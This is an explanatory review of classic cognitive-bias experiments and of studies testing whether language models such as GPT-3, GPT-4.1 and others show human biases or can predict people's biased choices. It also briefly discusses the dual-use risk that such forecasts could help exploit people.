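# Language Models That Predict Human Cognitive Biases: Uses, Misuses and Measurement

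## Cognitive biases, the experiments that show them, and language models

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment or choice from a stated standard of rationality, such as expected value or consistency. Random mistakes tend to cancel out across a crowd, but people who share a bias err in the same direction, so anyone who knows the direction can predict the error. Psychologists have catalogued more than 200 such biases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reproduce many of them in their own answers and can partly predict when people will commit them. Psychologists would like to use this ability to make inexpensive forecasts of human behavior. It also worries AI safety researchers, because a forecast of someone's errors can be used to exploit that person as well as to help them.

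### Three classic experiments

Much of the field grew out of the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with heuristics, shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgment. They compared these shortcuts to the way people judge distance by eye. Sharply visible objects look near, and this rule usually works because distant objects do look hazier. But when visibility is poor, it leads people to overestimate distances.

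One of their demonstrations concerned anchoring, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group that saw it written from 1 upward.

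The best-known design is the "Asian disease" problem from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and respondents must choose between two programs. The first group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

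| | Chose the certain program | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes described as lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Outcomes described as lives lost | 22% | 78% |

All four programs save 200 people on average, so no single answer is wrong by expected value. But consistency requires that a preference between two programs stay the same when only their description changes, and for many respondents it evidently would not have. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

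Status quo bias is the tendency to stay with the option already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested it on 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. In one question, students imagined inheriting a large sum and chose among four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance was all cash. In the other versions, a significant part of it was already in one of the four investments, and students were told that the taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant. In the neutral version, 32 percent of students chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 percent when the inheritance already held them and 21 percent when it held one of the other investments.

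Those percentages come from small groups (only 19 students saw municipal bonds as the status quo), so the pooled result is more reliable. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that an option's share of choices was roughly 0.17 plus 0.83 times its share in the neutral version when it was the status quo, and 0.83 times its neutral share when another option was. The less popular an option was in the neutral version, the more it gained from being the status quo. For example, an option that 25 percent of people would choose in the neutral version would get about 38 percent as the status quo and about 21 percent as an alternative to it.

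Status quo bias has replicated fairly well. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four scenarios in two preregistered experiments, each with a little over 300 American online participants. It found strong support for the effect in the scenarios about budgets, investments and college jobs, but no substantial support in the fourth, a choice of car color.

### Prospect theory and the price of a loss

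Prospect theory is Tversky and Kahneman's attempt to put several of these patterns into one equation. Its main departure from standard economics is that people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present position, where the standard theory has them value their total wealth. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted to data, the subjective value *v* of an outcome *x* is

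v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β determine how quickly extra gains and losses come to matter less. An exponent below 1 means that the second hundred dollars counts for less than the first. The multiplier λ (lambda), called the loss aversion coefficient, is how much more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. The median estimates, from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. That is a small sample for a number that later writers often treat as true of people in general. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances and understate moderate and large ones. The examples below omit these weights.

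A coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, or 50 cents, so someone who goes by expected value accepts it. If losses count double and everything else stays linear, the sum becomes 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 × 5 = −2, and the player refuses. The full function with the 1992 estimates gives about −2.2, so the player still refuses.

The disease problem works differently, because the exponent alone can produce the reversal. If the 0.88 curve applied to lives as it does to dollars, saving 200 people for certain would be worth about 14 percent more than a one-third chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths would feel about 5 percent worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. λ multiplies both sides of the second comparison and drops out, so it is a mistake to describe the problem as a case of loss aversion, as people often do.

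### How firm is the human target?

Anyone who wants to know whether a machine predicts human bias needs to know what the human bias is, and for loss aversion the answer is still in dispute. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and arrived at a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Two other analyses came out lower, as Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, recount. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart put the coefficient at 1.31 on the basis of 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif went back to the data of Brown and colleagues, kept only lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses and no ordering, and got 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion at all. (Yechiam is a party to this dispute as well as a chronicler of it.)

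The three meta-analyses' estimates of loss aversion lead to opposite predictions about a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5. The toss breaks even at a coefficient of 1.2, so a person with a coefficient of 1.96 or 1.31 would refuse it, while a person with 1.07 would take it.

Part of the disagreement is about experimental design. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, reran another team's tasks and replicated its finding of loss aversion. They then removed differences in how the tasks handled losses and gains, such as unequal ranges, losses listed in increasing order, and a status quo option, and concluded that small losses carry no extra weight. Others suspect that inertia explains some of the classic evidence. Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened* describes how the researcher David Gal came to doubt experiments in which people hesitate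 to part with a mug, because he thought most participants did not care much about the mugs. This evidence suggests that the loss aversion estimate of 1.96 describes behavior in the experiments researchers have typically run, but is much less reliable as a constant for new settings.

People also differ in how they weigh gains and losses. In college-aged laboratory samples, about one person in four is gain-seeking, meaning that they weigh gains more heavily than losses, and the share is substantially higher in the wider public. The average coefficient can be near 2 even when a large minority is gain-seeking, and a forecast based on that average will be wrong about them.

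Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer object to the standard itself. They hold that many so-called errors are sensible rules for ordinary environments, where information is incomplete and thinking takes time. Status quo bias is a good test of this view. Xiao and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the status quo: there are usually switching costs, an option that has worked before will probably work again, and a person whose current option is good enough has little reason to search for a better one. These reasons are sound in daily life, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias even in scenarios that ruled out switching costs and described the status quo in no more detail than the alternatives. Participants may still have relied on everyday assumptions. For example, someone who reads that they already work at a college might assume that they know and like their colleagues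 there. Xiao and colleagues judge that the rational accounts cannot explain the bias on their own, and the evidence supports that judgment.

Anchoring can be defended in the same way. Outside the laboratory, a number that someone mentions, such as the asking price of a house, usually does carry information, so it makes sense to move toward it. This defense doesn't apply to the wheel of fortune experiment, because everyone could see where the number came from. Moving toward a number may still be a sound habit in general, even though it led to wrong answers in the experiment.

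None of this matters much for a system that only has to predict people, because it needs to get the 72 percent and the 22 percent right whether or not the respondents reasoned well. But a system meant to correct people has to decide which answer is the mistake.

### What a language model takes from text

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that it assigns higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. To predict these words well, the model has to learn a good deal about the people who write them.

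That writing both displays human biases and describes them. People explain why they are holding on to a falling share, haggle from an asking price, or renew an insurance policy they have never compared with another. Textbooks, journal articles and popular psychology books name the biases, print the classic problems word for word and report the percentage of people who chose each answer. A model can therefore give the human answer to the disease problem either by imitating people who reason that way or by recalling what Tversky and Kahneman reported, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

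Describing a bias to a model can lead the model to imitate it. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave two models the abstract of one of the loss aversion meta-analyses and then offered them gambles. The size of the bias in the abstract predicted the size of the bias in the models' choices, even though the text presented loss aversion as a bias. Because the models had the abstract in their context when they chose, the experiment is only suggestive about what they absorb in training.

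After this first stage, developers train the model further. They show it examples of good answers, collect human ratings of its replies, and automatically reward it for solving problems with checkable solutions. This training changes which of the available answers the model tends to give. A model rewarded for correct arithmetic may well accept the $6-or-$5 coin toss, yet still be able to predict that many people would refuse it.

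### Measuring an effect

Psychologists usually detect a bias by comparing groups. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, use the standard design, in which a control group sees one version of a problem, a treatment group sees another, and the bias is the difference between their answers. Such a difference is called a treatment effect, the difference in average response caused by a change in wording, message or setting. In the disease problem, the treatment effect is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points in the share who choose the certain program. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the respondents would have answered differently under the other description. The experiment can't identify these respondents because each person saw only one version.

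Researchers who want to compare effects across experiments convert them to a common scale, an effect size. For two proportions p₁ and p₂ a common choice is Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

With the angles in radians, the disease problem gives h = 2 arcsin √0.72 − 2 arcsin √0.22 = 2.03 − 0.98 = 1.05. This is a very large effect by the usual rule of thumb, which treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For municipal bonds, which 47 percent chose when they were the status quo and 21 percent chose when another option was, h is about 0.6. The formula uses the arcsine because a difference of a given number of percentage points matters more near 0 or 100 percent. For example, a rise from 2 to 7 percent gives an h of 0.25, while a rise from 50 to 55 percent gives only 0.10.

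### A dual-use capability

A dual-use capability can serve beneficial and harmful purposes with little or no change. Predicting human error seems to be a clear example. Pilli and Nallur hope that a chatbot that can tell when its user is susceptible to a bias could step in and encourage a more deliberate decision. If a system correctly predicts that the heir with the inherited portfolio will keep whatever the money is already in, an honest adviser could use the prediction as a reason to ask what the heir would buy if the whole sum were in cash. But a dishonest broker could use the same prediction to decide where to put the money before the heir first looks at the account.

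It is less obvious how much a language model adds. Samuelson and Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people tend to keep their current option, so neither the adviser nor the broker needs a model to know it. A model would add to this if it could predict how strongly this particular person will be affected by this wording in this conversation, and if acting on that prediction moved people more than ordinary advice or salesmanship does. Experiments could test both conditions, and also the question that depends on them, whether a system that models human error well becomes more helpful, more able to manipulate people, or both.

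## Showing a bias and predicting one are different abilities

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents. A language model shows the bias if it also answers 10 cents. It might instead solve the puzzle correctly but answer 10 cents when a user tells it to play a hurried shopper. Or it might forecast what share of people will answer 10 cents, whatever its own answer would be.

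People can have one of these abilities without the other. A psychologist can predict that others will make an error without making it herself, and people who make the error usually don't know how common it is. An actor can convincingly give the wrong answer from a script without knowing the right answer or how many people in the audience would have got it wrong.

The two abilities are also separate in language models, and even a weak model can show a bias. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured the probability that six small open models, including GPT-2, assigned to each answer from 0 to 100 percent. A higher anchor mostly moved the probability toward higher answers. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and often fails to understand a question, so it could hardly predict how a group of people would answer one.

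Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, examined all three abilities on the same material, although they studied the difficulty of exam questions rather than bias. They used about 4,200 questions from a medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the American SAT, with difficulty ratings based on real students' results. They gave more than 20 models each question with its correct answer and asked them to estimate how hard students would find it. The rank correlation between estimated and actual difficulty averaged only 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1, so being better at solving problems did not make a model better at predicting how hard students would find them.

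The models then took the tests themselves. Their right and wrong answers matched difficulty for students even less well than their estimates did, because the models easily answered many questions that students found hard. When asked to play weaker students, they often kept answering correctly. Role play did improve GPT-5's estimates, however. When Li and colleagues averaged the estimates it gave under several student roles, the correlation with difficulty for students rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

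Other work on simulated exam-takers has found the same problem. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question Brazilian national test. It also says that a simulated class tends to be too uniform, with nearly every "student" getting the easy questions right.

Asking a model to play a person rather than predict one can change the result. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models could tell which replies in a debate had changed the original poster's view. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in the first person, false positives (changes of mind that did not happen) were at 37.6 percent and false negatives (real changes that it missed) were at 8.0 percent. When it answered as an outside observer, they were at 8.6 and 38.2 percent. Every model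 leaned toward predicting that the other person would not change their mind. People tend to err the other way, thinking that persuasion works better on others than on themselves.

Neither perspective is always better. In the persuasion experiment, the observer's judgments mostly responded to the features of a debate in a more human way. But in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026), which used data on people's beliefs and actions in wildfires, first-person prompts recovered the structure of those beliefs better than third-person prompts, possibly because the first-person prompts brought out human biases such as optimism. A model can also do badly from both perspectives. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues found that models including GPT-4o overestimated people's rationality both when simulating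 human choices and when predicting them.

### Human errors in GPT-3 and its successors

Most early studies tested only whether models show biases. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic problems from psychology. In one, GPT-3 read that a woman named Linda was outspoken, bright and politically active, and had to choose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. GPT-3 chose the second option, as people tend to, although it can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. It also gave the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar puzzles.

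Binz and Schulz classified all twelve of GPT-3's answers as human-like, but their standard was lenient because it counted both correct answers and common human mistakes. GPT-3 got six problems right and made the usual human mistake on the other six. One of the problems it got right was a card puzzle that most people get wrong.

GPT-3's answers stopped resembling people's when Binz and Schulz changed the problems slightly. In a puzzle about a city where 15 percent of cabs are blue and 85 percent are green, they asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, and GPT-3 answered 20 percent. When they garbled the bat-and-ball puzzle so that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, GPT-3 still priced the ball at 10 cents. These answers suggest that GPT-3 had learned what usually follows a familiar text and wasn't making the mistake for the reason people do. But familiarity can't explain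 everything, because GPT-3 also showed three of the six biases Binz and Schulz looked for when they gave it more than 13,000 choices between gambles, including a preference for guaranteed outcomes.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) reduced the problem of familiarity by using 150 new puzzles of this kind. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The answer is 59 days, but 30 is tempting. The study compared the answers of a series of OpenAI models with those of 455 people.

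| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Smaller models rarely made the tempting error, because they mostly failed to understand the puzzles. A model had to be fairly capable to make this error, and the next generation was capable enough to avoid it.

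Part of the improvement came from writing out the steps of a solution, which the ChatGPT models usually did unprompted. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the older GPT-3 model to use algebra, it gave the tempting wrong answer 29 percent of the time, down from 80 percent. But when they told ChatGPT-4 to give only a short answer, it still got 88 percent right, so written reasoning wasn't the whole explanation.

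GPT-3's own answers, used as a forecast of human answers, would have been far above the human figure of 55 percent, and ChatGPT-4's would have been far below it. These results don't show that ChatGPT-4 understood human error less well than GPT-3 did, because Hagendorff and colleagues asked the models to solve the puzzles and never asked them how people would do.

Human-like errors persisted on some kinds of questions. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separated questions about beliefs, such as how probable something is, from questions about preferences, such as which gamble to take. Among models from 2023 and 2024, larger and newer ones gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. On six preference questions, Claude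 3 Opus made the human choice four times and the older Claude 2 made it once. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct probabilities. They did not test this explanation. With only six preference questions, a difference of one or two answers also means little.

In the broadest survey, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 test cases about management decisions for each bias. Each test compared a model's answers to two versions of a problem. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager had to set a budget for promoting a service, and one version first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than 87 percent. Scores ran from −1 to 1, where a positive score meant a bias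 in the usual human direction.

All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models, and neither size nor general capability had a clear relation to how biased a model was. The average score was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring. But it was −0.42 for status quo bias and −0.69 for the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell assets that have gained value and hold on to those that have lost it. On both, the negative score meant that the models preferred change. Someone who used these scores to predict people would expect them to abandon the status quo, when Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that they cling to it. (Malberg and colleagues tested only models, so how people would answer these particular management problems is unknown.)

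The topic of a problem can also reverse a bias. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models choices between a safe option and riskier ones with the same expected value, described as gains or as losses. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the safe option 89 percent of the time under gains and 8 percent under losses, an extreme form of the human pattern. In a story about changing careers, they chose it 42 percent of the time under gains and 87 percent under losses. The framing effect disappeared when Payne reduced the choices to mathematical notation.

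The championship result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The game was tied in the gain version, but in the loss version the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, which gives a coach good reason to gamble. The career result is harder to explain without bias, so even the direction of a model's bias in one setting may be a poor guide to its bias in another.

A single model can avoid one human bias and still show another. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a 2026 model that returns a choice or a score with probabilities instead of writing text. Jev solved nine puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem correctly in all 500 attempts at each, but it also showed anchoring. The researchers mentioned the sum of two dice, then asked for the appropriate prison sentence in a shoplifting case. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months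 after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9. In the original experiment with legal professionals, the same two numbers produced averages of 5.28 and 7.81 months, so Jev's anchoring effect was about an eighth as large.

On a problem like the one about Linda, Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 runs and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Because those runs covered only two prompts, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more, and Jev answered incorrectly 54 percent of the time. Jev may have memorized the famous version, though the experiment can't establish that. Jev was also more sensitive to wording than its choices showed. In the disease problem, describing outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved barely changed its choices but raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by about 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the problem, the same change in wording lowered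 that probability.

### Copying reported behavior

Yechiam and Tarabeih investigated where the models' biases come from in a series of studies with ChatGPT-4o and the open model Qwen 2.5. They started with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that the two were worth exactly the same but that people preferred one of them, for instance choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a guaranteed amount of one currency.

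Since the currencies had equal value, the lottery was always worth 10. When the certain amount was also 10, following the human preference did not lower the payoff, and 37.5 percent of the simulated participants took the certain amount if it was in the popular currency but not if it was in the other one. When the certain amount was 5, following the preference halved the payoff, and 17 percent showed the same pattern.

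This might be reasonable, because a currency that other people like could have an advantage that the prompt left out. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore changed the numbers so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. If two currencies are equivalent, anyone would take the larger amount, so the choice isn't evidence of which currency people like. The models still favored the chosen currency about as strongly as before. In its written answers, ChatGPT interpreted the choices as a preference for that currency every time.

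The third study used invented results from an experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin tosses that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In one version, about 60 percent of people rejected the toss that could lose $5, and in the other, about 80 percent accepted it. The models then faced the same choices, and Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated each model's loss aversion from the loss at which it began to refuse. For example, a model that accepted a possible loss of $4 but refused one of $5 got a coefficient of (6/4 + 6/5)/2 = 1.35.

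When the prompt described loss-averse people, ChatGPT had an average coefficient of about 1.24 and Qwen one of 1.74. When it described people who took more risks, the averages were 1.07 for ChatGPT and about 0.93 for Qwen. The models copied the described behavior almost equally whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43, although a good forecaster would trust the larger sample more.

In the last study, described earlier, the models read abstracts of papers on loss aversion. ChatGPT's loss aversion coefficient was 1.09 with no paper to read, 1.79 after the abstract with the highest human estimate, and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. Qwen's coefficient moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 after the abstract with the lower estimate to 1.17 after the one with the higher. ChatGPT's coefficient also followed the estimates in the full papers, though less closely than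 those in the abstracts. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a seeming self-fulfilling prophecy, in which research on a bias makes the model more biased.

That reading goes somewhat too far, because the prompt told the models to answer the questions using only the information provided. A model that followed this instruction had little to use except what the paper reports about people, so it may have answered as those people would, which is closer to playing a person than to showing a bias. The currency studies don't have this weakness, because their prompt asked for the model's own preferences.

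Either way, a model that reproduces reported behavior can forecast well where the reports are accurate and the situation is similar. But it may repeat the errors of a small or unrepresentative study, and where the research is disputed, as with loss aversion, its answer may depend on which paper it was given most recently. This copying is also fairly easy to disrupt. In a follow-up, ChatGPT decided on all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, and the reported human behavior then affected its answer only where the gain and the loss were equal.

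### Similar choices from a different process

If models copy outcomes, their choices may resemble people's without coming from a similar process. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for this difference in 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They based their experiment on a theory of how people shop. According to the theory, a shopper first categorizes a purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter, depending on the context and on similar purchases in the past. The category then determines how much attention the shopper pays to quality and to price. In the simplest form, the value of a product is

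value = w_Q × quality − w_P × price

where w_Q and w_P are the weights on quality and price. In an organic farm store, a jar of jam seems like a luxury, so w_Q goes up relative to w_P and the shopper is more likely to buy the expensive jar. In a convenience store, jam seems like a staple and price matters more.

The experiment consisted of about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of 100 products. Before each choice, the models received either a neutral sentence or one of five kinds of cue. In one pair, for example, the sentence described the purchase either as a treat after a small reward or as an ordinary purchase with no special reason. Sun and colleagues also varied prices and product descriptions to estimate how strongly each model responded to price and quality under each cue.

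The models made choices like people's. Every model chose the premium product more often after a cue that suggested pleasure than after a practical cue, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. They also seemed to categorize purchases much as the theory predicts. When eight earlier examples in the prompt all suggested pleasure, the models chose the premium version of a new product 74 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when all eight were practical. The cues had the most effect on products that are neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolor paints.

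The resemblance broke down at the next step. Theory and earlier human studies imply that a shopper in search of pleasure becomes less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could measure this in ten of the models, which with five kinds of cue gave 50 combinations. Only 26 percent of the combinations moved in the human direction on both price and quality. Another 62 percent did so on one of the two, and 12 percent on neither. If the direction of each change were a coin flip, 25 percent would match on both, so 26 percent is no better than chance. (The 12 percent that matched on neither is lower than chance would give, so the changes were not simply random.)

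All ten models chose coherently, preferring lower prices and higher quality under every type of cue. But the cues changed the balance between price and quality differently across models, and written reasoning reliably produced the human pattern only when the cue came close to stating which kind of shopper the model should be.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms are distinct from human ones. The evidence is good but indirect, because they compared the models with a theory and with earlier studies and did not give people the same questions. If the theory is wrong about people, the contrast is less informative. They also tested only one kind of decision.

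### What a model's own errors reveal about its forecasts

An example with invented numbers shows why the mechanism matters. Suppose a premium jar of jam is 20 quality points better than a standard one and costs $4 more. A shopper who values a quality point at 0.2 and a dollar at 1 is undecided, since 0.2 × 20 − 1 × 4 = 0. In the farm store, the shopper's weights change to 0.3 and 0.8, so the premium jar comes out ahead by 0.3 × 20 − 0.8 × 4 = 2.8. Suppose a model keeps its weights at 0.2 and 1 but adds a bonus of 2.8 to the premium jar whenever the prompt mentions a farm store. At this price, the model makes the same choice as the shopper in both settings.

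If the price difference rises to $7, the shopper still buys the premium jar, because 0.3 × 20 − 0.8 × 7 = 0.4. The model's total is 0.2 × 20 − 1 × 7 + 2.8 = −0.2, so it chooses the standard one. An experiment at the original price could not have distinguished the model from the shopper, and a store that used the model to set prices would have wrongly expected this shopper to choose the standard jar. Sun and colleagues tested more complicated models, but their results support the same caution. Agreement between a model's choices and people's choices under one set of conditions is weak evidence that they will agree when the conditions change.

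*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) takes the argument further, claiming that any model must fail to match human responses on some inputs. Researchers would therefore have to check every simulation against people, and could just as well use the human data from the start. The first claim seems right, but it is true of any forecasting method. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a researcher who has checked a model on a good sample of problems can have some confidence in it on similar problems without running each one on people. It is hard, however, to know which problems are similar. A change that looks trivial to a person, such as a new price or a reworded story, may be a large one for a model that has learned outcomes without the process behind them.

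All of this concerns a model's own choices, but a model can predict a bias without sharing the mechanism behind it. It could weigh price and quality differently from people and still predict from its training data that shoppers in a farm store care less about price. Sun and colleagues never asked their models how people would choose, so the 26 percent doesn't measure how well those models can predict people. For the same reason, a model that makes no errors may still be good at exploiting people's errors, and a test for bias in its own answers would not reveal that ability.

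To measure how well a model predicts people, researchers have to ask it for a forecast and compare the forecast with what people do, preferably on problems whose results can't have been in its training data. They also have to vary the conditions, because a forecast based on memorized results can fail when those change, just as a copied choice can. Developers can give a model more evidence about human behavior by training it on real participants' choices, as they did with Centaur, but researchers still need to test it on situations unlike those in its training data.

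## How accurately models predict people's biased choices

A forecast of biased choices can be accurate at three levels: what one person will choose, how large the bias is in a group, and how the bias changes with circumstances. Accuracy at one level doesn't guarantee accuracy at the others. Suppose 55 percent of people take the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and 45 percent take it when they are described as deaths. This framing effect, measured by Cohen's h, is only 0.20. A forecaster who knows nothing about the individuals does best by always guessing the majority choice, and will be right 55 percent of the time. But those guesses imply that everyone takes the certain option under one description and nobody does under the other, which would be an effect of 3.14, the largest possible value of h.

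Another forecaster might assign the answers at random in the right proportions, 55 and 45 percent. This would match the size of the bias exactly but predict only 50.5 percent of individuals correctly, since 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505. Neither forecaster can tell whether the effect would grow if people were tired.

A percentage of correct predictions means little without a baseline. If 85 percent of people choose the same option, a program that always outputs that option scores 85 percent without using any information about individuals. For forecasts of which groups will show a bias, a similar baseline is to answer "biased" every time. A forecast of how a bias changes should at least be more accurate than assuming it stays the same.

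### A test with easy and demanding conversations

Pilli and Nallur measured all three levels in one project, in which 1,648 people each talked to a chatbot and then faced one of six decision problems. Three of the problems tested framing: a rescue plan for 100 people stranded in a tunnel, described by the number of lives saved or lost; a choice of restaurant, with the distance given in miles or minutes; and a choice between a car and public transport, with or without a note about emissions. The other three were Samuelson and Zeckhauser's status quo problems about a road safety budget, an inherited investment and an academic job.

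Before making a choice, each person had either an easy or a demanding conversation with a chatbot. In the easy one, the chatbot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the demanding one, it might describe four performing artists relative to one another (for example, one had twice as many shows as the first and half the pay), ask the person to compare them, and tell them to remember the last one. Two framing effects were larger after the demanding conversation. The effect of describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost rose from an h of 0.205 to 0.730, and the effect of the emissions note from 0.225 to 0.567. The type of conversation made no significant difference to the restaurant choice or the three status quo problems.

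Pilli and Nallur then had language models play each participant and counted each answer as a prediction of that person's choice. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three amounts of information: the problem alone; the problem, the person's demographic details and an instruction to act as a participant; and all of this plus the person's conversation with the chatbot.

| Choice | Problem alone | With demographics and role | With conversation as well |
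|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue plan | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Car or public transport | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Safety budget | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Academic job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

The conversation improved accuracy on two problems, transport and investment, and didn't help on the other four. Each problem had only two options, and reversing all the answers GPT-4.1 gave without the conversation would have worked about as well on those two. Reversal would have been right 66 percent of the time on transport, compared with 63 percent with the conversation, and 72 percent on investment, compared with 76 percent.

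Among the 44 people who had the demanding conversation and saw no emissions note, 38 chose the car. When GPT-4.1 was given only the problem, it answered "public transport" for all 44 and was right about six. When it was also given the conversation, it answered "car" for all 44 and was right about 38. Its accuracy rose from 14 to 86 percent, even though it never distinguished one person from another. The high score on the safety budget has a similar explanation. GPT-4.1 predicted that all 137 people whose status quo was an even split between cars and highways would keep it, and 117 did.

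Pilli and Nallur also replaced people's replies in the conversations with random text, and accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4.1 apparently relied on the chatbot's questions and the structure of the conversation, and made little use of what the person said. They warn that models can infer someone's susceptibility to bias from earlier dialogue and demographic cues, but their data support this only somewhat for groups and very little for individuals.

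### Finding a bias and exaggerating it

At the group level, GPT-4.1 usually got the direction of a bias right but its size badly wrong. The table gives effect sizes (h) after the easy conversation for people, then for GPT-4.1 with a neutral instruction, then for GPT-4.1 told to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases.

| Choice | People | GPT-4.1, neutral | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
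| Rescue plan | 0.205 | 1.770 | 0.690 |
| Restaurant | 0.291 | 0.648 | 1.170 |
| Car or public transport | 0.225 | 2.216 | 0.347 |
| Safety budget | 0.779 | 1.503 | 2.781 |
| Investment | 0.082 | 0.147 | 2.766 |
| Academic job | 0.463 | 2.776 | 2.193 |

On the rescue plan, GPT-4.1's framing effect was more than eight times as large as the human one. Much of this difference probably arose because Pilli and Nallur set the models to return their most probable answer every time, so an option that was only slightly more probable became the answer for nearly everyone. Asking a model for the probability of each choice would avoid this problem.

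They also used a coarser measure, which was whether GPT-4.1 and people agreed on the presence of a bias. People showed a statistically significant bias in six of the 12 combinations of problem and conversation. With the neutral instruction, GPT-4.1 agreed with people in nine of the 12, or 75 percent. It showed all six of the biases that people showed, plus three that they didn't. Predicting a bias every time would have matched people in six.

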